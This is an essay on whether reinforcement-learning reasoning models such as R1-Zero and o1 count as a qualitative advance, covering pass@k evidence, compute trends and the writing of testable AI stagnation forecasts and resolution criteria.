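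After 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, with about 5.3 million attempts in total, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, the same olympiad qualifier, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought had grown much longer, and words such as "mistake" and "verify" had become five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on and became frequent only after round 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at round 8,200, so this change may not have been entirely spontaneous.

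R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was cheap, taking 101,000 hours of processor time worth about $202,000. According to Epoch AI, pretraining the base model took 2.664 million hours on the same type of chip, so reinforcement learning added about 4%. Under McGrew's log-linear rule, 4% more pretraining would have brought less than a fiftieth of the benefit of a tenfold increase.

### Whether the base model already had the ability

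DeepSeek's own researchers thought that pretrained models had much unused potential. V3-Base had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem.

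Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the model's score is the average over all the problems. Imagine a test with two problems, where the base model solves one 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its score with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But from 14 attempts onwards the base model scores higher, and with 256 attempts it scores over 99% while the trained model is stuck at 50%.

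Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing on every benchmark and in every model family they tested, usually when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the chains of thought behind the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions. For 24 of the 25 questions the base model had answered, at least one chain of thought was sound. On AIME, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't.

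The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models quicker to find solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation from a stronger model raised the score however many attempts the model was allowed per problem. The researchers left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would also do this.

### Replies to the pass@k result

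Much of the evidence for crossings was weak. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine published models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically clear crossing, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested.

Part of the problem was the limit on answer length. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit before finishing in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%, and the marking program counts an unfinished answer as wrong. Yang then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at some point between 11 and 63 attempts, while two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

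One of the two small models was ProRL, whose developers had argued in 2025 that earlier experiments hadn't trained for long enough. In this test, ProRL still fell behind its base model as the number of attempts grew, despite its longer training. Yang's own training runs also fell behind their base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

But Yang's explanation for the crossings is less discouraging than the one Yue and colleagues gave. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Hard problems became easier on average, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. These problems accounted for the whole loss at large k. A model can therefore get much better at most hard problems and still score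 below its base model on this measure.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blamed diversity collapse on continued training on problems the model can already solve. In their experiment, increasing the passes through the training problems from 5 to 20 raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so the model could learn only from penalties for wrong answers. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

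With ordinary training, the model also learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. This suggests a new ability, but a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve these problems on rare occasions.

Two other results from 2026 appear to support Yue and colleagues, but both come from GSM8K, which is too easy to reveal much. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied a model with about a billion parameters. Its pass@256 was already 94.5% before training, which left little room to show a new ability, but it still rose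 to 96.9%.

Bangera and Gupta also trained simple detectors to spot reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. These studies measured different things in different models, and a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved.

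### Why the length of the task matters

The claim that the base model "already had" a solution means little without a limit on attempts, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. Yue and colleagues recognized this and used numbers of attempts that were practical. But the number of attempts a base model needs depends heavily on how long the task is.

Suppose each step of a solution must be right, errors are independent, and training raises the chance of getting a step right from 80% to 98%. For a solution with 10 steps, the success rate rises from 11% to 82%, and the base model needs about 15 attempts to match the trained model's chance of succeeding in one. For a solution with 100 steps, the success rate rises from about one in 5 billion to 13%, and the base model needs about 700 million attempts. The base model could usually get each step right, but in practice it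 could not produce the long solution. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

Both sides may therefore be right about different tasks. On short problems, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing solutions more likely. That is weak evidence about proofs or programs with hundreds of steps, where a more reliable model may often succeed while a less reliable one fails at any realistic budget. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning contest, suggested a limit on this benefit when o1 came out, noting that o1 made far fewer mistakes when the steps of a task resembled those in its training.

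### How much compute the improvements needed

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that most of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer answers. In one example he examined, reinforcement learning gave a moderate boost when the chain of thought stayed the same length, and letting the model write about 30 times as much gave a larger one. Developers pay for training once, but they or their customers pay for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

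Ord then read the slopes off OpenAI's charts for o1, which had no numbers on the compute axis but covered about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore improved the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference. If so, ten times as much reinforcement learning has the same effect as about 3.2 (√10) times as much inference, and getting from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 fitted this estimate: the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

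| Way of using more compute | Increase needed to go from about 20% to 80% on AIME | Increase needed to match 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 100 times | About 1,000 times |
| More reinforcement learning | About 10,000 times | About 1,000,000 times |

The last column is much less certain, because it combines Ord's ratio with other people's estimates of how pretraining compares with inference. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is roughly the step between GPT generations, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

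Scaling up reinforcement learning nevertheless took little extra compute at first, because developers had been using so little for it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total training compute. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, that other companies were close to it, and that perhaps one more tenfold increase remained that would add little to the total.

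The slowdown that this seemed to imply didn't appear over the next ten months. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best score rose about 15 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Ord may still have been right about the slopes, which describe what happens when a developer runs a given method for longer. Developers may also have found better methods, better training problems or more money.

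### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In its first analysis of the trend, Epoch looked at the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and found that two lines meeting at a bend fit their scores better than a single straight line. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one was 1.3 to 3.1.

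The estimated date of the acceleration counts against crediting it to reasoning models, because the 90% interval, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before o1-preview came out in September. But the method may have made the estimate too early. It fits two lines that have to meet, and if capabilities actually jumped in September and then grew faster, those lines could fit the data only by bending before the jump.

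Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed this restriction. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicted results that weren't used to fit it. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

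Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch estimated rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The comparison has no control group after February 2025, because Epoch counts every later model as a reasoning model. It also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of longer answers or other changes in those months.

Reasoning training seems to explain at least the initial jump in scores. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, built on the same base model, scored 139.7 less than a month later, a gain that would have taken about a year at the older rate. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on larger pretraining, scored 137.6 in February 2025, well below the 142.7 that o1 had reached two months earlier. The faster growth since the initial jump could have several causes.

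The size of the jump in years depends on the trend used for comparison. The best score rose by 12.7 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1 in December. Against a trend of 6 points a year, o1 was about 1.6 years ahead. But that trend includes models released after o1-preview. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was only 3 points a year, which would put o1 about 3.7 years ahead. Both estimates are rough because GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points.

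### The verdict under each definition

| Definition of a qualitative advance | Do reasoning models qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new architecture | No | R1-Zero is the same network as its base model, with different parameter values |
| An emergent ability | No | The training changed while the size of the model stayed the same |
| A jump above trend | Not with a ten-year threshold; with two or three years, it depends on the trend | o1 was about 1.6 or 3.7 years ahead |
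| A task that the old method can't do with 100 times the compute | Often not for short problems; possibly for long ones | Base models can catch up within about 100 attempts, if something picks out the right answer |
| A better scaling exponent | Not for pretraining; probably for inference | Models began to gain much more from long answers |
| A new training signal | Yes | Automatic marking let models learn reasoning that no person had written down |
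| A new use of compute | Yes, if a minor source that becomes a major one counts | Answers many times longer became worth paying for |

The capped-compute row is the least settled. 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* reports that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier leading models had scored below 2%. This looks like a new kind of ability, but the comparison doesn't show what the earlier models could have done with 100 times the compute.

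The case for calling reasoning models a qualitative advance is strongest under the two definitions based on a new source of improvement. It doesn't depend on the outcome of the pass@k dispute. Even if the base model could already produce every solution, developers had found a way to get large gains from automatic marking and longer answers, and they have kept using it. Whether that counts against a stagnation forecast is a separate question.

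### Scoring a forecast made in 2023

Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that there would be "no qualitative advance except from compute and training", and two judges scored the forecast in 2025 using DeepSeek's results.

On one view, the forecaster was right. R1-Zero is the same transformer as V3-Base. It was trained further with reinforcement learning and uses more compute to write longer answers, but the forecast exempted changes in training and compute. Chains of thought and reinforcement learning for language models also both existed before 2023. If Yue and colleagues are right, there was no new ability in any case.

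The other judge takes "training" to mean more of what developers were already doing, and rules the forecaster wrong. Reinforcement learning added about 4% to the cost of training and multiplied the AIME score by five. Spending the same amount on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

With equal total compute, the old model would also get as many tokens per question as R1-Zero used. It could make many attempts and submit its most common answer, but this mainly helps when the right answer is already the most common one. If the judges let a program pick out the correct attempt, the old model might catch up, and the second judge might have to change the ruling.

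The judges agree on every number but disagree on two points the forecast didn't specify: whether "training" covers any training or only the kind in use in 2023, and whether the old model may have its answers checked.

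## How to write a stagnation forecast that can be proved wrong

Two more sentences in the 2023 forecast would have prevented the judges' disagreement, one saying what "training" covered and the other saying whether a program could pick out the old model's correct answers. Such sentences are resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. To write good ones, a forecaster has to work out beforehand how people will disagree.

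### What a testable forecast contains

People with confident opinions about AI's future tend to state them vaguely, as Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine learning and computer security, complained in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024). Skeptics will claim that AI can never reason, but not that it will never beat a human at Go, because one game could refute that. Optimists likewise promise AI as smart as someone with a PhD, but don't predict that it will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

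The clairvoyance test checks a forecast's wording by supposing a clairvoyant who can see the whole future but can't read the forecaster's mind. The wording passes if the clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it meant. "Will transformers make significant progress before 2030?" fails badly, because even a clairvoyant who knew every model and every test score of the next three years would have to ask which gains are significant and whether a network that is half transformer counts. The Berkeley exam forecast comes much closer to passing, although the clairvoyant might ask which department sets the exam.

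A forecast needs a date, a measurable event, and a named source to decide whether the event happened, because people who agree on the event may trust different reports of it. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions about the future, one user created markets on ten predictions about AI in 2026 by Rob Toews, who writes for Forbes. One prediction was *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*. The user promised to follow Toews's later published verdicts, even when disagreeing with them, and so felt free to bet too. This rule is clear, but it is hardly neutral because Toews judges his own predictions.

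A forecast also needs rules for awkward cases. In February 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wanted to predict whether an AI would solve the hardest problem at an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The hardest is usually the sixth and last problem, but not always. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* quotes his rule. Problem 6 would count unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases problem 3 would count instead. Christiano would have preferred to choose the problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. He gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem and an 8% chance of winning a gold medal. In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard but failed on problem 6, which counted as the hardest under his rule.

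The last requirement is a probability. Carlini asked for one so that forecasters who turn out to be wrong can tell whether they were confident or only guessing. It also helps to score old forecasts in public without editing them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks does this every year, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* he used green for exactly right, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic.

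### Why "nothing significant will happen" is hard to pin down

A single significant event before the deadline refutes a prediction that nothing significant will happen. Jessica Taylor, who compiled *2023 in AI predictions*, had trouble finding specific, falsifiable predictions from people who expected slow progress. A commenter replied with an example that was surely specific enough: some experts had put the chance of AGI by 2027 below 1%, and its arrival in that year would prove them badly wrong.

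Someone who forecasts no significant progress can decide after an advance that it wasn't significant. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini recalled people saying in 2024 that language models had levelled off at about GPT-4. When reasoning models appeared, some of them admitted that they had drawn the line in the wrong place and drew a new one, which they called the real limit. Carlini asked anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to a line that would change their mind if models crossed it.

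Carlini suggested four possible limits: language models might be unable to learn a new board game just from its rules, produce anything better than their training data, reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead, or generate new knowledge. By March 2025 he considered the first three partly wrong. He found the last one hard to state formally, because most new ideas are old ones applied to a different problem. He had set limits of his own around 2021, when he thought that training on next-token prediction would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He dropped that view when models produced such answers.

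People sometimes learn from a success that the test was a poor one, and they can then honestly change the criterion. But the old forecast should still count as a failure, and the new criterion should start a new forecast with its own probability. It also helps to write down in advance what each result would mean. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* separated results that might generate hype from those that would reveal something new.

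### Three meanings of "hitting a wall"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, tried to define stagnation precisely in the Manifold market *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*. By a wall he meant that progress in underlying capabilities had "slowed greatly compared to the pace of 2021-2023", regardless of AI's economic effects. The slowdown had to happen by the end of 2025. He will decide the outcome from his reading of consensus opinion, with a poll if necessary. In September 2024 traders put the chance at 23%.

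Some traders disagreed about what they were betting on. One asked what would happen if models kept improving but each small gain took much more work and money, and how much more would be enough. Another thought that steady improvement couldn't be a wall. A third pointed out that under Mowshowitz's definition it could, if the improvement was much slower than before, and the second reluctantly agreed. The definition was clear enough to take precedence over the ordinary meaning of the title, but it didn't specify how large a slowdown had to be to count as "great".

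It would have helped if Mowshowitz had set a numerical threshold, such as counting deep learning as having hit a wall only if the yearly gain on a named index fell below half its 2021–2023 average. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the rate nearly doubled in 2024, so by this rule deep learning had not hit a wall by the end of 2025. Consensus opinion is a reasonable substitute when the answer is this obvious, but it's least reliable in close cases, when traders most need a rule.

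Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, made the phrase famous with a 2022 essay, but he uses it differently. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he wrote that a key claim of the essay was about pure scaling, which means adding more data and compute. On that reading, deep learning can hit a wall while new methods rapidly improve capabilities. Reasoning models could therefore be evidence for Marcus's claim and against Mowshowitz's.

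Manifold's much smaller market, *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, has a simpler flaw, which is that its written rule reverses its title. The rule is to answer no if there has clearly been no significant progress in 2026, and otherwise yes, but a lack of progress would suggest a wall and so a yes to the title's question. The creator also promised to compare the best models of 2025 and 2026 on benchmarks in January 2027, but wrote that the meaning of "significant" progress depended on the benchmarks of 2026 and "cannot be provided in advance".

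In December 2025 the market's price was 21%. Going by the title alone, this meant that a wall was unlikely, but under the written rule it meant a 79% chance of no significant progress in 2026. Given how much progress there was in 2026, the market would resolve yes under the rule but no under the title, and the creator had ruled out cancelling it. The rule also changes the period from 2023–2025, when the title's wall would occur, to 2026, the year whose progress is compared.

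### Carlini's question about architecture

Carlini asked his readers how likely it was that the best AI system in 2027 or 2030 would still be recognizable as a slight modification of the transformer-based language models of 2024. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* gives his criteria. Llama 3, an open model from 2024, has many refinements, but someone who knew the transformer of 2017 would recognize its core idea. Carlini will judge future systems by the same standard. He counts any non-transformer design, such as a diffusion or state-space model, as new.

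The comparison with Llama 3 is useful because it shows how much change Carlini would still call slight. But the question doesn't pass the clairvoyance test. Developers can alternate attention layers with layers from state-space models, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory, and Carlini doesn't explain how he would classify the resulting network. Diffusion language models are a harder case. They start with a masked or noisy draft and improve many words at once, often using a transformer. Under Carlini's rule, such a system would be a new architecture, though a person from 2017 might recognize nearly every layer.

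In November 2025 the market gave an 80% chance that transformers would still lead on 1 January 2027 and a 52% chance for 1 January 2030. It had only four traders, so these numbers are weak evidence. A Metaculus question on whether transformers would lead on "most natural language processing benchmarks" on the same date in 2027 stood at 92%. Forecasts for the two dates differed more sharply among readers who answered Carlini's survey. Carlini (2025) reported that they were almost certain that transformers would dominate in 2027 and highly confident that they wouldn't in 2030. Three years seemed to him a short time for such a change, but he noted that transformers were themselves only a few years old.

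Another Manifold market is about whether transformers are the last technology that machine learning needs before AGI. Its AI-generated criteria require evidence that no "fundamentally new architectural paradigm or technological breakthrough was necessary". A clairvoyant who could see only what will happen couldn't settle that, because if developers reach AGI with a new architecture, the clairvoyant would also have to know whether they could have done so without it.

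### Seven things that supposedly need a breakthrough

A commenter on Taylor's list made a more ambitious attempt, predicting that seven things would not happen "without a breakthrough substantially more significant than the invention of transformers".

| What AI will not do without the breakthrough | Limit on training for the task | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invent new things in science and technology, roughly as humans do | No narrow training for a specific subtask | 80% |
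| Routinely act as a full adviser on strategy to company executives | None | 75% |
| Do the same for politicians | None | 72% |
| Learn to drive from a human teacher without causing accidents | About as many lessons as people need, and no other driving data | 67% |
| Win gold at the IMO | About as many mathematics problems as a contestant sees in a lifetime | 65% |
| Play Diplomacy better than any human, with a reputation to protect | About as many games as human players play | 60% |
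| Do the same in Go | The same | 55% |

The limits on data are the best part of the list, because they stop a developer from succeeding just by training for longer on the task. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned from 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000. Under the commenter's limit, AlphaGo Zero's victories wouldn't count, and neither would those of a larger version that played even more games.

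The Diplomacy limit has the same effect. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman at the board game Diplomacy?* (2022) estimated in October 2025 that this would happen in July 2027. A program that became superhuman through millions of practice games would not disprove the commenter's forecast.

Most of the limits leave some room for scale, because they apply to training on the task and a developer could still pretrain a much larger model on other text. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so scale alone might eventually reduce the task data needed to below the limit.

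It is also hard to get anyone to run such tests. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO without tools, and Willison relayed a developer's note that it had not been trained specifically for IMO problems. But its training text almost certainly contained far more mathematics than any contestant had read, so the result doesn't refute the commenter's prediction. To test it, a laboratory would have to remove nearly all the mathematics from a model's training text, which would make the product worse.

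Taylor predicted that an AI would probably not finish the video game *Ocarina of Time* by 2033 with less than 100 hours of practice on Zelda games and no walkthroughs. Christiano objected that an attempt would require training a new language model without any text about Zelda and doing a lot of engineering with no obvious economic value. He guessed that developers who made a serious effort would have a 25% chance of success within two years. Taylor's prediction has the same difficulty, because if no AI has succeeded by 2033, that may only mean that nobody tried.

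The breakthrough clause causes more trouble than the limits on data. A prediction of the form "no X without a breakthrough" is wrong only if X happens without one, so when X does happen, the forecaster can save the prediction by finding something to call a breakthrough. Judges would have to rank inventions by significance, starting with the transformer. Its compute-equivalent gain is about 7 in Ho and colleagues' estimate and about 350 in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to 2023 budgets. An invention with a gain of 50 would therefore rank far above the transformer by the first figure and far below it by the second.

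The first item on the list shows how the verdict on a prediction can depend on definitions. AI made major mathematical discoveries in 2026 using reasoning models. The prediction still stands if reasoning training was a bigger breakthrough than the transformer. Otherwise, it may already have failed, unless mathematics doesn't count as science or 10,000 cooperating agents don't work "roughly the way humans do it".

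The commenter's percentages could also have two meanings. Each could be the chance that AI won't achieve something by a certain date without a breakthrough, or the chance that, if AI does achieve it, a breakthrough comes first. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of achieving it by that date, and that a breakthrough comes first in half of those cases. The chance of achieving it without a breakthrough is then 5%, so the first meaning gives 95% and the second gives 50%. The commenter gave no dates, which suggests the second meaning, but a judge needs to know which one was intended.

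### Leaked questions and saturated benchmarks

A model that has seen the test questions in training can answer from memory. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* includes a discussion of how Metaculus guarded against this by counting only the most recent olympiad. This rule is easier to check than a ban on training with past questions, but it doesn't exclude a model trained on the latest questions. Traders on the Manifold gold-medal market asked what would happen if the laboratories' systems had finished training after the 2025 olympiad, or on contaminated data. A developer can rule this out by fixing the model's parameters, and giving a referee a digital fingerprint of them, before anyone publishes the questions.

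In 2023, GPT-4 often failed small puzzles such as arranging letters in a grid under a few conditions. Taylor expected that the best language model at the end of 2024 would solve fewer than four of eight such puzzles, seven of which she had kept secret and offline. Christiano was more optimistic and gave a 70% chance that a system would solve a similar grid puzzle of his own by then. Taylor later reported that o1 had solved seven of her eight.

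Memory of the answers can't explain that result, but eight puzzles is a small sample. A model with a 50% chance of solving each one would solve at least four of them 64% of the time. Once someone sends secret questions to a company's model, the company has a copy, so an evaluator should use each set only once or run the model on a computer that the developer can't access.

A stagnation forecast is too easy to win if it relies on a saturated benchmark, one on which the best scores are near the maximum. The best models score 94% on FrontierMath, so "no gain of more than ten points by 2030" can't fail. Cutting the error rate from 6% to 0.6% would be a large improvement, but it would raise the score by only 5.4 points. Optimistic forecasts can also be too easy. In June 2026, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that AI would reach 80% on FrontierMath's first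 three tiers, so by then a forecast that it would was almost certain to be right. Forecasters can guard against both problems by setting several thresholds, as Ajeya Cotra does when she pairs an easy prediction with a hard one.

### Rewriting the 2030 forecast

The forecast that transformers will make no significant progress before 2030 beyond compute and training can mean several things. Five questions, each with a deadline of 31 December 2029, cover most of them. A yes to any question counts against one version of the forecast.

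These rules apply to all five. The starting point is what was public on 31 December 2026. Both sides agree on one open-weight model from that date and keep a copy, because companies withdraw or change the models they serve. Each side names a referee, and the two referees choose a third. In any test, a system submits one answer per task, with no outside program to pick the best of many. If nobody runs a test, the referees cancel that question instead of recording a no, which avoids the problem with Zelda.

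### A new architecture

*Will fewer than half the layers of the highest-scoring open-weight model on Epoch AI's general capability index use attention?*

Someone can check this version of claim (a) by counting. "Attention" here means the original transformer's formula, including the exponential function. A layer that attends only to the previous few thousand tokens still qualifies.

The question is about open-weight models because anyone can inspect them, while leading companies keep their own designs secret. A company could stop using attention in its closed models in 2027 without the public knowing. But open models are some months behind closed ones, so a new design from the last half of 2029 could fail to appear in an open model before 2030. The forecaster could instead ask each company to tell a confidential auditor only whether its best model passes.

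People will argue about hybrids and about whether half is the right threshold. A forecaster could also cheat by relying on names. For example, "linear attention" drops the exponential function, which lets the layer work as a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory. If the forecast defines attention by its formula, a different mechanism doesn't count as attention just because a developer kept the name.

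### Old and new methods with the same budget

*When the best public recipe of 2029 gets 10²² FLOP and the best public recipe of 2026 gets ten times as much, will the new one still score higher on 500 unseen tasks?*

This tests claim (c) most directly. The budget covers all the compute, including any spent on teacher models and on the answers. No curve fitting is needed, because the test only checks whether the old recipe catches up when given ten times the compute. The smaller run would cost around $14,000 and the larger around $140,000, assuming about $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

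A threshold of tenfold improvement in three years separates the main estimates of progress. If methods improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, they will be about 4 times better after three years, which is below the threshold. At Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 a year, they will be about 22 times better and exceed it.

The most likely dispute is over training text, because by 2029 the internet will contain much writing by models stronger than any from 2026. A recipe that uses this text benefits from the compute that went into those models, but its own compute total doesn't include it. The referees should therefore run the new recipe twice, once with only text from before 2027, and count a win only if it comes in that run. This rule will miss some real improvements in data, and the whole test may miss methods that work only in very large models.

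An optimist could cheat by tuning the old recipe badly. The simplest defence is to let the person predicting stagnation tune it, with the same budget for trial runs as the optimist.

### A break in the trend

*Will any new record on Epoch AI's index be at least two years ahead of a trend of 14 points a year?*

Suppose the record is 200 in March 2028 and a new model scores 235 six months later. A gain of 35 points would take 2.5 years at the old rate, and half a year has passed, so the model is two years ahead and the answer is yes. The jump should count only if Epoch's central estimate of the new model's training compute is less than ten times that of the previous record holder. This limit is meant to keep a sudden rise in spending from producing a yes.

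Forecasters need to fix the rate now so that they can't choose it later. For example, o1 was 3.7 years ahead of the slowest earlier trend, but only about one year ahead of the trend of 8.3 points a year that Epoch estimated for the period before April 2024. A forecaster could have made o1 pass or fail a two-year test by choosing between these rates.

The main dispute will be over revised scores, because Epoch recalculates its index as it adds benchmarks, and a model's score may move by several points. Using the first score Epoch publishes for each model would at least be consistent. Laboratories could also affect the result through the timing of their releases, without intending to cheat. If a laboratory released nothing for 18 months, three ordinary steps could look like a jump. Releasing a slightly better model every month could hide a real jump.

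### A task beyond the old method

*Will a system complete at least 10 of 20 named jobs, none of which the stored 2026 model can do with 100 times the compute per attempt?*

The new system must also have used no more training compute than the stored model, counting the compute used to train any teacher models. This is demanding, because a company that achieved something new with its largest model would have to repeat it in a smaller one. But without this condition, scale alone could produce a yes, and the question would no longer test the forecast.

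Both sides have to choose the jobs now. One might be to keep a small charity's accounts for six months with no more errors than its usual bookkeeper makes. Another might be to propose a research question that specialists, without knowing who wrote it, rank above most proposals from PhD students in their field. The second job would test the ability to choose good ideas, which the mathematical results of 2026 mostly didn't test.

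Referees will probably disagree about how much human help a system can have, so each job needs a limit, such as one hour of answering the system's questions. A developer could cheat by training on the 20 jobs, so the public list should describe only the type of job, and the referees should choose the charity or the field of research on the day. A sceptic could also rig the test by filling the list with jobs that need a body or a licence, since software can't sign a prescription however good it is at medicine.

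### Learning from less data

*Will a system learn at least 8 of 10 newly invented computer games, each to the level an average adult reaches in 20 hours, from 20 hours of play or less?*

Metaculus users gave a 60% chance that "high-impact research" on reducing the amount of data needed for pretraining would appear before 2026. Even someone who could see the future would have to ask how much impact counts as high. A result measured in hours of play is easier to judge. Games that didn't exist when a model's training ended work better for this than Go or Zelda, because nobody has to remove text about them from the training data.

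The stored 2026 model attempts the same games. If it also passes, the ability isn't new and the answer is no. As before, the new system can't use more training compute than the stored model.

People will argue about how to count the hours. The limit should cover all copies of the system together, because a thousand copies that play for 20 hours each have had 20,000 hours of experience. If a system writes its own simulation of the game and practises on that, the simulated moves should also count toward the limit. Thinking about the game in text shouldn't count, since people do that too.

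A developer could invent a million games and train on them, in the hope that the ten new ones would resemble some of them. The referees can't easily forbid this, but they can give the stored model the same training beforehand so that both systems benefit.

### Scoring the answers

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to "no advance" scores 0.01 if no advance comes and 0.81 if one does. For someone who gives 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. Anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

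The confident forecaster gains 0.15 over the cautious one by being right and loses 0.45 by being wrong. The two would do equally well on average if the true chance of no advance were 75%, and saying 90% would do better only if the chance were higher. On average, forecasters get the best score by reporting the probability they believe rather than exaggerating it.

Carlini's readers would have benefited from this kind of feedback. He asked them for ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the right answer, including one for how well AI would do in programming contests. Their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them.

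One score is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a forecaster who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten. Five questions are better, but they aren't independent, because a single invention in 2028 might produce a yes to three of them. Forecasters can get more information, and sooner, by giving a separate probability for each year. If the risk is constant, a 73% chance of no advance in three years is the same as a 90% chance in each year, and the first yearly forecast can be scored after 12 months.

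The scoring rule also needs to be in writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* announced that the criteria for the blog's 2023 forecasting contest were ambiguous and that two possible calculation methods produced different winners. If people can revise their forecasts until 2029, the obvious ambiguity is whether the first probability counts, the last one, or the average over time.

### Betting on the outcome

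A bet gives both sides a reason to settle the wording before they know whom it will favour. Suppose one person puts the chance of no advance at 90% and another puts it at 60%. They could bet at 75%, with the first staking $75 and the second $25. By their own estimates, each can expect to gain $15.

Waiting three years makes the bet much less attractive. At 5% interest, $75 left in a bank would earn about $12, most of what the first person expects to win. They can fix this by investing the stakes and letting the winner take the proceeds. Play money avoids the lost interest but gives people less reason to take part.

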